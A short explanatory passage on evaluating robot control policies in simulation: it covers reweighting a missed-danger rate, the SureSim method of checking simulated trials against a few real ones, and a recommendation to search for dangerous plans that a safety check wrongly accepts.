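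For the wheeled robot, the correction instead lowers the missed-danger rate, from 33 to about 18 per cent. Roughly 70 per cent of all the disturbances made the simulated robot leave the track, compared with half of those in the sample, so the correction weights the results to match the full set. But these disturbances came from a search for failures, so even the corrected rate is weak evidence about ordinary driving.

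The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that uses a few real trials to check a much larger number of simulated ones and estimates a policy's real performance with a margin of error. But when the simulated results were only weakly correlated with the real ones, adding simulated trials made the estimate no more precise than using the real trials alone.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* also cites a recommendation to report the two kinds of error separately and to search for bad cases that a check wrongly accepts. The search matters because tests of randomly chosen plans can easily miss the few dangerous ones that an optimiser would pick.
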